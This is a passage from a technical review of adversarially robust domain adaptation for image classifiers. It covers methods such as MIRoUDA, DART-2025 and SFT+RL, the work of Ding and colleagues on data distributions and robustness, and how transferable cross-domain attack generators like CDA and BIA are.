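Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. On the photograph-to-sketch pair of PACS, the full method had 79.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 60.6% without the loss on pseudo-labels, to 76.1% without the alignment loss, and to 75.4% when the first pseudo-labels were kept throughout.

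When the network relabelled the images continuously, without checking whether it had improved, it scored 67.9% on this pair, well below the result with fixed labels. On two pairs of digit datasets, continuous relabelling beat fixed labels by 8 and 11 points. Adding the check, which uses labelled target images, gave the best result on all three pairs, so a developer with no target labels could lose part of DART-2024's advantage.

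### Changing what the network learns from noisy labels

Yin and colleagues accept that some pseudo-labels will be wrong and change the features that the network learns from them. Their method, MIRoUDA, trains two networks side by side and averages their predictions. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and aims to learn features that reveal little about the perturbed image but much about its class. It also aims to reduce the mutual information between the two networks' features, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on both.

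After several approximations, the loss for the first network is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(p_1(\tilde{x}_1),\hat{y}\big)+\alpha\,\|F_1(\tilde{x}_1)\|_2^2-\beta\,\|F_1(\tilde{x}_1)-F_2(\tilde{x}_2)\|_2^2+\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_0(x),p_1(x)\big)$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two networks' features, $\tilde{x}_1$ and $\tilde{x}_2$ are versions of the target image $x$ perturbed to attack each network, and $p_0$ is the output of the original adapted network. The first term is ordinary adversarial training on the pseudo-label $\hat{y}$. The second keeps the feature norms small, and the third pushes the two networks' features apart. The fourth keeps the predictions on clean images close to $p_0$, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.01.

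The terms are only loosely linked to mutual information. A network could shorten its features without changing any prediction by halving them and doubling the weights of its final layer. Pushing two networks' features apart also does not make them independent. If the second network's features were the negative of the first's, they would be far apart, but each would completely determine the other. The terms may still be useful in practice, but the theory does not establish that they are.

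With a ResNet-50 and CDAN, MIRoUDA averaged 88.6% clean accuracy on Office-31 and 84.3% under PGD-20 at 8/255. On Office-Home, it averaged 63.6% clean accuracy and 55.2% under attack, compared with 61.4% and 43.0% for the plain recipe. The gain on VisDA-2017 persisted under AutoAttack, with 52.3% accuracy for MIRoUDA and 29.8% for the plain recipe.

In an ablation on A→W, the pseudo-label term alone gave 88.7% accuracy on clean images and 76.7% under attack. Adding the penalty on feature length changed these to 79.8% and 88.7%. Accuracy that is higher under attack than on clean images suggests a fault in the test. Adding the term that ties clean predictions to a fixed, previously adapted network raised clean accuracy to 93.7%, and the full method reached 94.3% clean and 91.2% under attack. Most of the recovery in clean accuracy therefore came from the previously adapted network.

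The second network helped most clearly on A→D, where pushing the two networks' features apart raised accuracy under attack from 76% to 83%. All the A→D figures in this comparison are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 images, so the gain may be seven images from one collection.

MIRoUDA also tested how much the original labelling network matters. On A→W, training with labels from DAN, which had 84.2% clean accuracy, gave 81.8% clean and 77.4% robust accuracy. Labels from SDAT, a newer UDA method with 93.7% accuracy, gave 93.7% clean and 90.6% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose by 13 points with no change to the defence, which is roughly what we would expect from the example with 30% wrong labels.

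### Distilling an ordinary network into a robust one

DART-2025 relies even more heavily on a fixed adapted network. To avoid the entanglement that Huang and colleagues describe, it uses separate networks for adaptation and adversarial training. It first adapts a teacher network through ordinary UDA, using any method, and then freezes the teacher. It then trains a robust student with the same architecture to imitate the teacher.

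Let $h^*$ be the teacher's answer and $h$ the student's. The group's bound on the student's total target error is, in the case where each mistake counts as one,

$$\Pr[h(\tilde{x})\neq y]+\Pr[h(x)\neq y]\;\le\;\Pr[h(\tilde{x})\neq h^*(x)]+\Pr[h(x)\neq h^*(x)]+2\Pr[h^*(x)\neq y]$$

The first two terms on the right measure how often the student's prediction differs from the teacher's on perturbed and clean images. Training can lower both at once because the teacher's predictions stay fixed. The last term is twice the teacher's error, which the second step cannot change.

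For each target image, the algorithm makes a perturbed version using the teacher's answer as a pseudo-label. It then updates the student with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\Big[w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x_i),p(\tilde{x}_i)\big)+w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x_i),p(x_i)\big)+\|E^*(x_i)-E(x_i)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The student's predictions $p$ on the perturbed and clean images should match the teacher's prediction $p^*$ on the clean image, and the student's clean features $E$ should match the teacher's $E^*$. The weight $w_i$ is close to one when the teacher is confident and close to zero when its predicted probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. Images with uncertain teacher predictions therefore count for less, but none are discarded as they would be with a strict threshold.

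The table lists clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack on Office-31, in percent. All networks are ResNet-50s. The first two rows come from Yin and colleagues, who used PGD-20 at 8/255. The others come from Huang and colleagues, who used I-FGSM, an iterative attack similar to PGD, with 40 steps and a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255). UPA is a UDA method that trains on pseudo-labels.

| Method | Adapted with | A→W | W→A | All six pairs |
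|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | CDAN | 88.7 / 76.7 | 69.3 / 60.3 | 82.6 / 62.6 |
| MIRoUDA | CDAN | 94.3 / 91.2 | 72.2 / 67.2 | 88.6 / 84.3 |
| DART-2025 | CDAN | 94.1 / 94.7 | 71.3 / 69.3 | 88.0 / 87.4 |
| Joint adversarial training | UPA | 89.3 / 75.6 | 72.8 / 67.5 | 86.6 / 74.9 |
| DART-2025 | UPA | 92.1 / 75.9 | 74.9 / 66.1 | 88.4 / 78.0 |

With CDAN, the student's errors on clean and attacked images add up to 24.6 percentage points, one point more than twice the teacher's error (23.6). By these figures, the student imitates its teacher almost perfectly. However, the student was tested on its training images, which made imitation easier, and the doubts about the strength of the attack apply here too.

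DART-2025 had a smaller advantage over joint adversarial training when the UDA method was UPA. Joint training lowered UPA's clean accuracy by only about 2 points, compared with 18 for CDAN. DART-2025 was just 3 points more robust on average, and on A→W the two were practically equal. Keeping adaptation and adversarial training separate seems to matter much less with this kind of UDA method.

On Office-Home, the CDAN version of DART-2025 had 66.6% accuracy both with and without the same attack. The undefended network had 68.9% accuracy without the attack and 34.5% under it.

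### Adapting CLIP with a falling threshold

SFT+RL, by Desale and colleagues, uses pseudo-labels to train a CLIP network whose image encoder is a ViT-B/32 transformer. The name stands for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Desale and colleagues describe the second stage as "reinforcement-inspired" rather than conventional reinforcement learning. This stage has no explicit policy to optimise and is essentially self-training on confident pseudo-labels.

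In the first stage, a new linear classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder trains on clean and perturbed source images for ten passes. After two of them, CLIP's final projection layer begins to train as well, at a much lower learning rate. The rest of the encoder stays frozen. The second stage repeats a short cycle three times. The network labels the target images, keeps those whose highest class probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, mixes them with source images, and trains for two passes on clean and perturbed versions of the mixture. The threshold then falls:

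$$\tau_{k+1}=\max(0.7,\;0.9\,\tau_k)$$

The threshold falls from 0.85 in the first cycle to 0.765 in the second and 0.70 in the third, so that training starts with the most reliable labels and adds harder images as the network improves.

On Office-Home, SFT+RL averaged 69.4% accuracy on clean images and 54.5% under a PGD-20 attack at 2/255. Desale and colleagues report 57.8% clean accuracy and 1.4% under attack for DANN, and 56.5% and 40.7% for DART-2024. On the Product→Real World task, SFT+RL had 76.5% clean accuracy and 55.6% under attack, compared with 63.5% and 43.6% for DART-2024.

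The baselines almost certainly did not use CLIP. Desale and colleagues do not say which backbone the baselines used, but their clean and PGD-20 figures for ARTUDA, SRoUDA and DART-2024 on the photograph-to-sketch pair of PACS match the ResNet-50 results of Wang and colleagues to the decimal. The Office-Home averages are nearly the same. The comparison therefore reflects both the new training method and a network pretrained on hundreds of times as many images.

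Comparing SFT+RL with and without its second stage is fairer because the backbone stays the same. Averaged over Art→Clipart and Art→Product, the CLIP network reached 56.8% clean accuracy and 48.9% under attack after the first stage, which uses only source images. This was already better than the DANN-based network with adversarial training on target pseudo-labels (51.9% and 43.9%). The second stage, which trains on target images, raised the figures to 68.4% and 59.2%, a gain of about ten points under attack.

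There is little evidence that the falling threshold matters much. On Art→Clipart it gave 53.9% accuracy under attack, while fixed thresholds of 0.70 and 0.85 gave 53.5% and 53.2%. Fixed thresholds of 0.75 and 0.80 gave only 44.2% and 48.6%. Much of this variation may be chance, since there is no obvious reason for the middle values to be so much worse than both ends.

The robust accuracy of SFT+RL is also surprising because so little of the network changes. CLIP's projection is a linear map, so the two trained parts together form a linear classifier on frozen features. Schlarmann and colleagues found the original CLIP completely non-robust at the same budget, and Shafahi and colleagues traced robustness mainly to the layers that compute features. A linear classifier would have to ignore almost everything the attack changes in those features to keep 79% of its clean accuracy. The reported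 figures come mainly from PGD-20, and AutoAttack would be a more reliable test.

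## The view that some image domains are harder to defend than others

A network trained on catalogue photographs may resist attacks poorly on webcam shots because it loses robustness when the domain changes, or because webcam shots are inherently harder to defend. On the second view, the statistics of the images limit how robust training can make a network, whatever the source domain, so a network trained only on webcam shots would do little better.

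*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) begins by comparing MNIST and CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy of the best networks of the time differed by less than three percentage points between the two datasets. But standard adversarial training gave 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, and only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, about a tenth as large. Handwritten digits and colour photographs differ in many ways, so the researchers looked for cases where the task stays the same and only the pixel values change.

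### One task, two boundaries

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of images. Transforming every image in a way that can be undone does not change the Bayes error, because a classifier can first undo the transformation. But the transformation can change the robust error, because the attacker perturbs the transformed image, and undoing the transformation may turn a small perturbation into a large one.

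Ding and colleagues illustrate this with random images of $d$ pixel values, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one version, an image belongs to class 1 if its first pixel value is above 1/2. In the other, it belongs to class 1 if the average of all its pixel values is above 1/2. An invertible map turns one version into the other. Both versions have a perfect classifier, so their Bayes error is zero.

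A 32 by 32 colour image has $d = 3{,}072$ values. When the class depends on one pixel value, an attacker with $\epsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$ has to push that value across 1/2, which is possible only if it is already within $\epsilon$ of 1/2. The probability of this is $2\epsilon$, or about 6%.

When the class depends on the average $\bar{x}$, the attacker can move every value by $\epsilon$ in the same direction and so shift the average by $\epsilon$ as well. But the average of thousands of random values is nearly always very close to 1/2, so this shift nearly always changes the class. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of images that escape:

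$$\Pr\big[\,|\bar{x}-\tfrac12|\ge\epsilon\,\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})}{\epsilon^2}=\frac{1}{12\,d\,\epsilon^2}\approx 0.03$$

The robust error is therefore at least 97%. The paper gives a weaker bound, $1-1/(4d\epsilon^2)$, or about 92%, because its proof sets the variance of a pixel value at 1/4. That is the variance of a value that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the variance of a uniform value is 1/12. The paper's bound still holds, since the mistake only loosens it. The actual robust error is even higher than 97%, because the budget is about six times the standard deviation of the average, so the attack succeeds on practically every image.

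The example is less serious than these percentages suggest, because it concerns the classifier with the best clean accuracy. A classifier that gave every image the same class would have an error of only 50% under attack. The example shows that two tasks with the same Bayes error can differ greatly in how much clean accuracy and robustness conflict.

Ding and colleagues also prove a more general result for uniformly random images with ten equally common classes. If a classifier has perfect clean accuracy, an attacker can fool it on at least 94% of images with a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5. Real images are nothing like uniform noise, however, and the group's own experiment shows that robustness depends heavily on the data distribution. They rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and trained a network with a provable guarantee. It had 97.65% clean accuracy and a provable error of at most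 3.0% under any allowed attack. On the original MNIST, the same method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.7%.

### Retraining on altered images

The main experiments alter MNIST and CIFAR-10 gradually. Smoothing blurs the edges of the MNIST digits, which adds intermediate greys to images that are otherwise nearly black and white. Saturation does roughly the opposite to CIFAR-10. At level $p$, it replaces each pixel value $x$ with

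$$\hat{x}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, higher levels push values towards 0 or 1, and lower levels pull them towards mid-grey.

Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version and tested them on images from that version. The results therefore measure how robust a network can become on one kind of image, not whether that robustness transfers to another kind. They attacked the networks with PGD, using a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

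| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothing level 5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothing level 8 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
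| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

From the original CIFAR-10 to saturation level 16, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks fell by only two points, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose by 36 points. Judged by clean accuracy alone, the two versions would seem almost equally difficult.

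The saturation formula suggests why. Pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by less than the budget, so an attacker can turn one into the other. At saturation level 16 they become 0.19 and 0.81, a difference far larger than the budget. With full saturation, a network could round every pixel to the nearer extreme and erase any perturbation smaller than 0.5. But saturating ordinary photographs before classifying them would not defend against attacks, because an attacker could perturb the photographs first, and the filter would amplify the perturbation along with the picture.

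Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that the attacker has fewer possible perturbations because pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. But when they let the attack push pixels beyond the valid range, accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed at any saturation level they tried. A white catalogue background therefore probably doesn't help a defence merely because white pixels can't get brighter.

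The other explanation was that saturation moves the classes further apart. Distance between classes correlated with robustness but could not account for all of the differences. The group lowered the contrast of the original and the rounded MNIST until the classes were as close together as in MNIST at smoothing level 5. Accuracy under attack was still 94.9% on the original digits and 98.5% on the rounded ones, compared with 89.6% on the smoothed ones. Intermediate greys at the edges seem to reduce robustness more than a uniform loss of contrast does, at least on simple images.

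Results on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, point the same way. Adversarial training gave 81.2% clean accuracy and 65.3% under attack on the original images. When Ding and colleagues used an edge detector to reduce the images to line drawings, it gave 87.2% and 86.6%. Ordinary networks reached 88.3% accuracy on the drawings, compared with 92.7% on the originals, so a domain can be easier to defend even when it is harder to recognise.

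The experiment closest to a change of camera or lighting used gamma correction, a common exposure adjustment that raises each pixel value to a power $\gamma$. Values of $\gamma$ below 1 brighten the image, and values above 1 darken it. Between $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave nearly constant clean accuracy, but under adversarial training both clean and robust accuracy varied considerably. One likely reason is that exposure changes the size of pixel differences relative to the attacker's budget. Two dark pixels with values of 0.1 and 0.2 are 0.13 apart after correction at $\gamma = 0.6$ but only 0.07 apart at $\gamma = 1.4$, while the budget stays at 0.031.

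These results do not establish a maximum robustness for any kind of image. Zimmerli and colleagues cite later work in which CIFAR-10 networks became more robust with larger models and large amounts of synthetic training data, levelling off only near 90%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded also fooled people. The 43.2% in the table reflects the training methods and data of 2019 as well as the nature of the photographs. In Ding and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising when they reached the full training set. On the MNIST variants, however, making the networks four times as wide did not close the gap. The wider networks scored 94.9% under attack on the original digits and 83.8% at smoothing level 8.

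In Office-31, the Amazon domain has more than three times as many images as Webcam. If separate models were adversarially trained on the two domains, Webcam's smaller training set alone would probably make it look harder to defend.

### Retained shares on Office-Home

Ding and colleagues' results suggest that plain, high-contrast pictures should be easier to defend than cluttered photographs full of intermediate tones. Wang and colleagues' Office-Home results allow a rough check. They do not report the share of clean accuracy retained under attack, so the figures below are their AutoAttack accuracies divided by the matching clean accuracies, in percent, at a budget of 2/255. The first figure in each cell is for TRADES trained on source images only, and the second is for DART-2024, which also trains on unlabelled target images (here in the version with perturbed source images).

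| Source | Art as target | Clipart as target | Product as target | Real World as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | – | 68 / 84 | 59 / 79 | 57 / 64 |
| Clipart | 49 / 58 | – | 67 / 81 | 57 / 70 |
| Product | 42 / 53 | 68 / 89 | – | 59 / 72 |
| Real World | 58 / 63 | 76 / 90 | 71 / 84 | – |
| Mean | 50 / 58 | 71 / 88 | 66 / 82 | 58 / 69 |

The order is Clipart, Product, Real World, Art for every source and both methods. Adversarial training on pseudo-labels gives the same order. Some gaps are too small to mean much by themselves, such as the two points between Product and Real World for TRADES trained on Art, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

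PACS shows a similar gradient when photographs are the source. With DART-2024, networks retained 96% of their clean accuracy on sketches, 91% on cartoons and 70% on art paintings. With source-only TRADES, they retained 84%, 65% and 53%, respectively. Sketches are mostly dark lines on a white page, which makes them the closest of these to Ding and colleagues' edge drawings. This resemblance may also explain why robustly pretrained networks withstood attacks better on sketches than on photographs.

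Clean accuracy does not explain the order of the domains. DART-2024 networks trained with Clipart as the source had 58.0% clean accuracy on both Product and Real World, but under AutoAttack their accuracy was 47.0% on Product and 40.4% on Real World. With Real World as the source, clean accuracy was 16 points lower on Clipart than on Product, but the share of clean accuracy retained under attack was higher on Clipart.

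Similarity between source and target also does not fully explain why some domains are harder to defend. Product photographs presumably look more like Real World photographs than clipart does, but networks trained on Real World retained more of their accuracy on Clipart than on Product. If similarity were decisive, the ranking of target domains should change with the source.

Art's low share may partly reflect its small number of images, but the other three domains are about equal in size and still differ.

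Differences in the difficulty of individual pictures are harder to rule out. All four domains have the same 65 classes, but they show different objects, and the class proportions may vary. A typical clipart mug may be an unusually clear example of a mug, so a network recognises it with a wide margin and an attack needs a larger perturbation to change the prediction. Real World and Art may contain more borderline pictures that a network only just gets right. Such pictures would also make a domain harder to defend, but because of what they show rather than their pixel statistics.

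### Background, contrast and resolution

The digit datasets come closer to isolating the background, because MNIST-M is MNIST with photographic backgrounds. Wang and colleagues used MNIST and MNIST-M as targets, with USPS, the house numbers of SVHN, and a set of synthetic digits as sources. The table again gives retained shares, in percent, calculated from their AutoAttack and clean accuracies at 2/255. Source-only TRADES is listed first and DART-2024 second.

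| Source | MNIST as target | MNIST-M as target |
|---|---|---|
| USPS | 99 / 100 | 79 / 90 |
| SVHN | 90 / 100 | 69 / 87 |
| Synthetic digits | 98 / 99 | 69 / 88 |

Networks retained less on the photographic backgrounds in every case. Training on unlabelled target images narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, the backgrounds also lowered the TRADES networks' clean accuracy by 29 to 38 points, so many of the digits they still recognised may have been close to the decision boundary. MNIST-M also adds colour and varies the contrast between digit and background, so the comparison does not show which change matters most.

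A change in contrast can severely reduce a network's accuracy if it has not trained on the new contrast, but can have little effect if it has. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested a shift from one contrast level to another on SVHN. Baseline networks correctly classified slightly more than 30% of the images with the new contrast, while networks trained with a learned model of the contrast change approached 60%. These figures measure accuracy under a natural shift, not an attack. Ding and colleagues trained ordinary networks on each altered version of the data, and these networks lost almost no clean accuracy under moderate changes.

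Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures overlaid with coloured geometric masks. The resulting robustness extended to masks with a different structure, but not to masks in different colours. This suggests that such training can depend heavily on the colours it uses. Because the masks are plainly visible, the result provides little evidence about robustness within a small pixel budget.

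Resolution determines the number of pixel values, $d$. In the example with random images, increasing $d$ makes no difference when the class depends on one value, but it makes the classifier steadily more vulnerable when the class depends on the average. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tests the effect of resolution on 16 trained models for each dataset and resolution, comparing the success rates of PGD attacks at equal mean squared changes to the image. Adversarial training gave the most robust model in nearly every case, but the best network sometimes changed with the resolution. On the ResynthDB dataset, it was a MobileNet at resolutions of 64 and 128, an EfficientNet at 256, and at 400 a CLIP-based classifier that first compressed images as JPEGs. A ranking of defences at one resolution may therefore not hold at another.

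Networks normally receive Office-31's Amazon, Webcam and DSLR images at the same size, so any difference in robustness between the domains would have to come from background, lighting, noise or blur, not the number of input pixels. If the Office-Home pattern holds, the Amazon images should be easier to defend because of their white backgrounds and studio lighting, but Zhang and colleagues' source-trained SRDC networks retained about 67% of their clean accuracy on both A→W and W→A.

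## Whether attacks built on one domain work on another

Nearly all the robust accuracies so far apply to an attacker who has both the network and the exact image it will classify. A real attacker may have less. Someone who wants to fool a webcam classifier may have the network but only catalogue pictures to prepare with, or may have only a different network trained on catalogue pictures. Sometimes the attacker can't edit the image file, and the perturbation has to reach the network through the camera.

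An attacker who has collected only catalogue pictures can still use PGD on a new webcam image, because PGD uses only the victim network and that image. The lack of webcam images matters when the attacker has to prepare the attack before seeing any. An attacker without the victim network has to use a transfer attack, perturbing images to fool a surrogate network in the hope that they also fool the victim. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) lists the surrogate network, the surrogate's dataset and the attack algorithm as the main influences on success. Cross-domain experiments often change the network and the dataset together, so it is easy to attribute a failure to the wrong one.

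### Generators trained on paintings and X-rays

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator, a network that perturbs an image in a single pass. During training, the generator alters images such as paintings, and a clipping step keeps each change within a set limit. A frozen classifier then scores the original and altered versions, and training adjusts the generator to worsen the classifier's prediction on the altered one. The paintings need no labels because the classifier's prediction on the original can serve as one. Once trained, the generator can perturb any image, including photographs unlike its training images.

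The generator maximises a cross-entropy loss computed on a difference of scores:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}\big(D(x')-D(x),\,y\big)$$

Here $D(x)$ and $D(x')$ are the classifier's scores for the clean and perturbed images, and $y$ is the class of the clean image. The usual loss depends only on $D(x')$. Using the difference between the two sets of scores rewards the generator for how far it moves them. In one test with paintings, this raised the fooling rate on a VGG-16 network from 79.2% to 87.0%. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was right.

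The table shows fooling rates in percent on ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. The surrogate ChexNet was trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The other surrogates and all the victims are ImageNet classifiers.

| Surrogate | Generator's training images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Paintings | 99.0 | – | 47.9 | – |
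| VGG-16 | Comics | 99.6 | – | 58.2 | – |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.4 | – | 52.6 | – |
| ResNet-152 | Paintings | 85.9 | – | 98.0 | – |
| ResNet-152 | Comics | 88.8 | – | 94.2 | – |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 93.3 | – | 99.0 | – |
| ChexNet | Paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | – | 29.0 |
| ChexNet | Comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | – | 31.8 |
| ChexNet | X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | – | 20.5 |
| None (random noise) | – | 23.6 | 18.1 | – | 17.1 |

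The paper's headline figure of about 99% comes from the easier setting, in which the attacker has an ImageNet classifier and only the generator's training images come from elsewhere. The victim is the same network or a close relative, such as VGG-19 for VGG-16. The abstract mentions medical images in the same sentence as this figure, but the generator trained on X-rays against ChexNet, an X-ray network, reached only 21% to 41%. On ResNet-50, it changed only four percentage points more predictions than random noise. The 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion, also for attacks built on ChexNet, come from a perturbation budget of 32/255, at which random noise alone fools the same networks 40% to 61% of the time.

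With an ImageNet surrogate, the choice of training images made fairly little difference. Against ResNet-152, a generator built on VGG-16 reached 48% with paintings, 58% with comics and 53% with ImageNet photographs. Changing the target from VGG-19 to ResNet-152 lowered the generator's results by 41 to 51 points. An older method that adds one fixed pattern to every image did better on ResNet-152 (63.4%) but worse on VGG-19 (73.1%). Guessing the wrong network can therefore weaken an attack much more than lacking images from the right domain.

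A similar architecture does not guarantee that attacks will transfer well. ChexNet is a DenseNet-121, yet attacks built on it were less effective against the ImageNet DenseNet-121 than against the other two victim models. What the two networks have learned seems to matter more than their design.

The surrogate model used to build an attack can be trained without labels. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) used autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct images, to attack ImageNet classifiers. The autoencoders trained on unlabelled paintings produced the more transferable perturbations.

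### From ImageNet to unknown tasks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, studied the reverse direction, from ImageNet to other domains. Their attacker has ImageNet and its public classifiers but knows nothing about the victim's images, classes or network, and can't query the network. This is closer to the position of someone attacking a private webcam system.

An ImageNet classifier's final layer sorts images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A perturbation that makes it mistake one breed of cat for another may mean nothing to a network that distinguishes aircraft. Layers in the middle of the network respond to more general patterns, which a classifier for other objects probably needs too. The group's method, BIA, therefore trains a generator $G_\theta$ to disturb those layers:

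$$\min_\theta\;\cos\big(f^L(G_\theta(x)),\,f^L(x)\big)$$

The function $f^L$ gives the features at layer $L$ of the surrogate. The cosine is 1 when the clean and perturbed features point in the same direction, and training lowers it. The loss does not depend on any classes, so the attacker does not need to know the victim's classes.

Results from disturbing different layers support this reasoning. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, disturbing an early layer worked best against distant datasets such as CIFAR-10, and a middle layer against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. A deep layer was better for attacking other ImageNet networks. The group concludes that low-level features are more alike across domains than high-level ones.

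They also tested random normalization, which rescales the training images with random means and spreads to imitate datasets with different brightness and contrast, and domain-agnostic attention, which averages the feature maps in a layer and uses the average to weight the loss towards the object. With VGG-19 as surrogate, random normalization lowered the victims' average accuracy on the bird, car and aircraft tasks from 58.7% to 47.8%, whereas ordinary augmentation with random crops, flips and colour changes weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 62.3%.

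The table shows the victim models' accuracy, in percent, under attacks that used a DenseNet-169 as surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10/255. CDA is the generator method of Naseer and colleagues, here trained on ImageNet. The coarse tasks are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN (house numbers), and the fine-grained tasks are classifying bird species, car models and aircraft types. The ImageNet average includes the surrogate itself.

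| Attack | ImageNet | Coarse tasks | Fine-grained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 85.4 | 90.9 |
| PGD | 34.6 | 76.8 | 84.1 |
| CDA | 12.4 | 65.1 | 61.9 |
| BIA | 12.1 | 66.7 | 29.2 |
| BIA with random normalization | 7.4 | 62.9 | 27.7 |
| BIA with attention | 7.3 | 67.3 | 20.8 |

PGD perturbations are highly effective against the network they were crafted on, but they did much less damage outside ImageNet. Disrupting intermediate-layer features made a large difference on the fine-grained tasks but none on average on the coarse ones. DenseNet-169 was a favourable choice of surrogate. Averaged over four surrogates, Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA) reduced accuracy on the fine-grained tasks to 46.5%, or to 36.4% with the attention module.

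Results on the individual coarse-grained datasets differ even more. With VGG-16 as surrogate and random normalization, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 20.8% on CIFAR-100, but only from 77.6% to 67.6% on STL-10 and from 96.0% to 88.0% on SVHN. Distance from ImageNet can't fully explain this, because STL-10 consists of photographs of animals and vehicles. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that the fine-grained victim models normalize their inputs as ImageNet networks do and use large images, while the coarse-grained ones do neither. Fine-grained classifiers also usually start from ImageNet weights and may inherit weaknesses from them.

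Training one generator against four surrogates at once made BIA much stronger on the fine-grained tasks. Accuracy under attack fell from 53.0% to 29.2% for one bird classifier, but by only about two points on CIFAR-10.

An attacker training on catalogue images would have much less data than ImageNet provides. The Amazon set in Office-31, for example, has 2,817 images. "Beyond ImageNet Attack" (BIA) tested a similar case by training its generator on 5,794 bird photographs, about twice as many, with a bird classifier as the surrogate. The attack lowered accuracy on ImageNet from about 74% to 44%, but left it at 68.3% on cars and 82.6% on CIFAR-10. It still transferred to other domains, though much less reliably.

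Newer generators are stronger on the same fine-grained tasks. *NAT* (2025), which trains generators to attack individual neurons, reduces the victim models' average accuracy to 40.9%, compared with 50.9% for BIA and 70.7% for CDA in the same test. Accuracy falls to 18.0% if the attacker can make ten attempts on each image, and to 12.4% with forty. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) claims that attack models trained only on ImageNet can also make the victim model output a class the attacker chooses. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) finds that the success of generators varies with their training objective, so one generator's failure is weak evidence that others will fail.

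### Adapted networks on Office-31

Zhang, Zhou and Zhang also tested transfer on Office-31 in their study of attacks on adapted networks. They trained DAN, DANN and CDAN networks on each source-target pair, and used perturbations computed on one network to attack another. DAN reduces a statistical distance between the two domains' features and has no discriminator. The perturbation budget was again about 13/255. Each cell gives accuracy in percent for A→W, followed by the average over all six pairs.

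| Victim | No attack | Attack from DAN | Attack from DANN | Attack from CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 79.6 / 81.9 | 48.8 / 41.2 | 39.5 / 47.6 | 40.9 / 47.3 |
| DANN | 87.4 / 84.1 | 45.7 / 38.8 | 32.3 / 34.8 | 31.2 / 35.2 |
| CDAN | 92.3 / 87.7 | 53.7 / 44.4 | 38.2 / 39.4 | 37.5 / 39.1 |

Attacks built on DANN damaged CDAN almost as much as attacks built on CDAN itself. Attacks built on DAN, a less closely related method, transferred slightly less well. On A→W, attacks built on the other two networks hurt DAN more than attacks built on DAN itself. An attacker with full access to DAN could have used those perturbations too, so the 48.8% figure understates the danger from such an attacker.

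These results apply to an attacker who knows a great deal about the data. In every test, the surrogate and victim had adapted from the same source to the same target, and only the attacker's knowledge of the network varied. The study therefore doesn't measure how much harder the attack becomes without webcam images or the labelled catalogue. The shared data may also explain why the distance between the domains had no clear effect. Under attacks built on DANN, the CDAN networks kept 44% of their clean accuracy on the four pairs that combine web and camera images, and 46% on the two pairs that involve only cameras.

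Retraining CDAN on a mixture of clean and DANN-perturbed images raised its average accuracy on such attacks from 39.4% to 76.8%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 87.7% to the same 76.8%. The perturbations came from a fixed surrogate, so this shows that a network can learn to resist a known attacker, which is easier than resisting one who switches surrogates.

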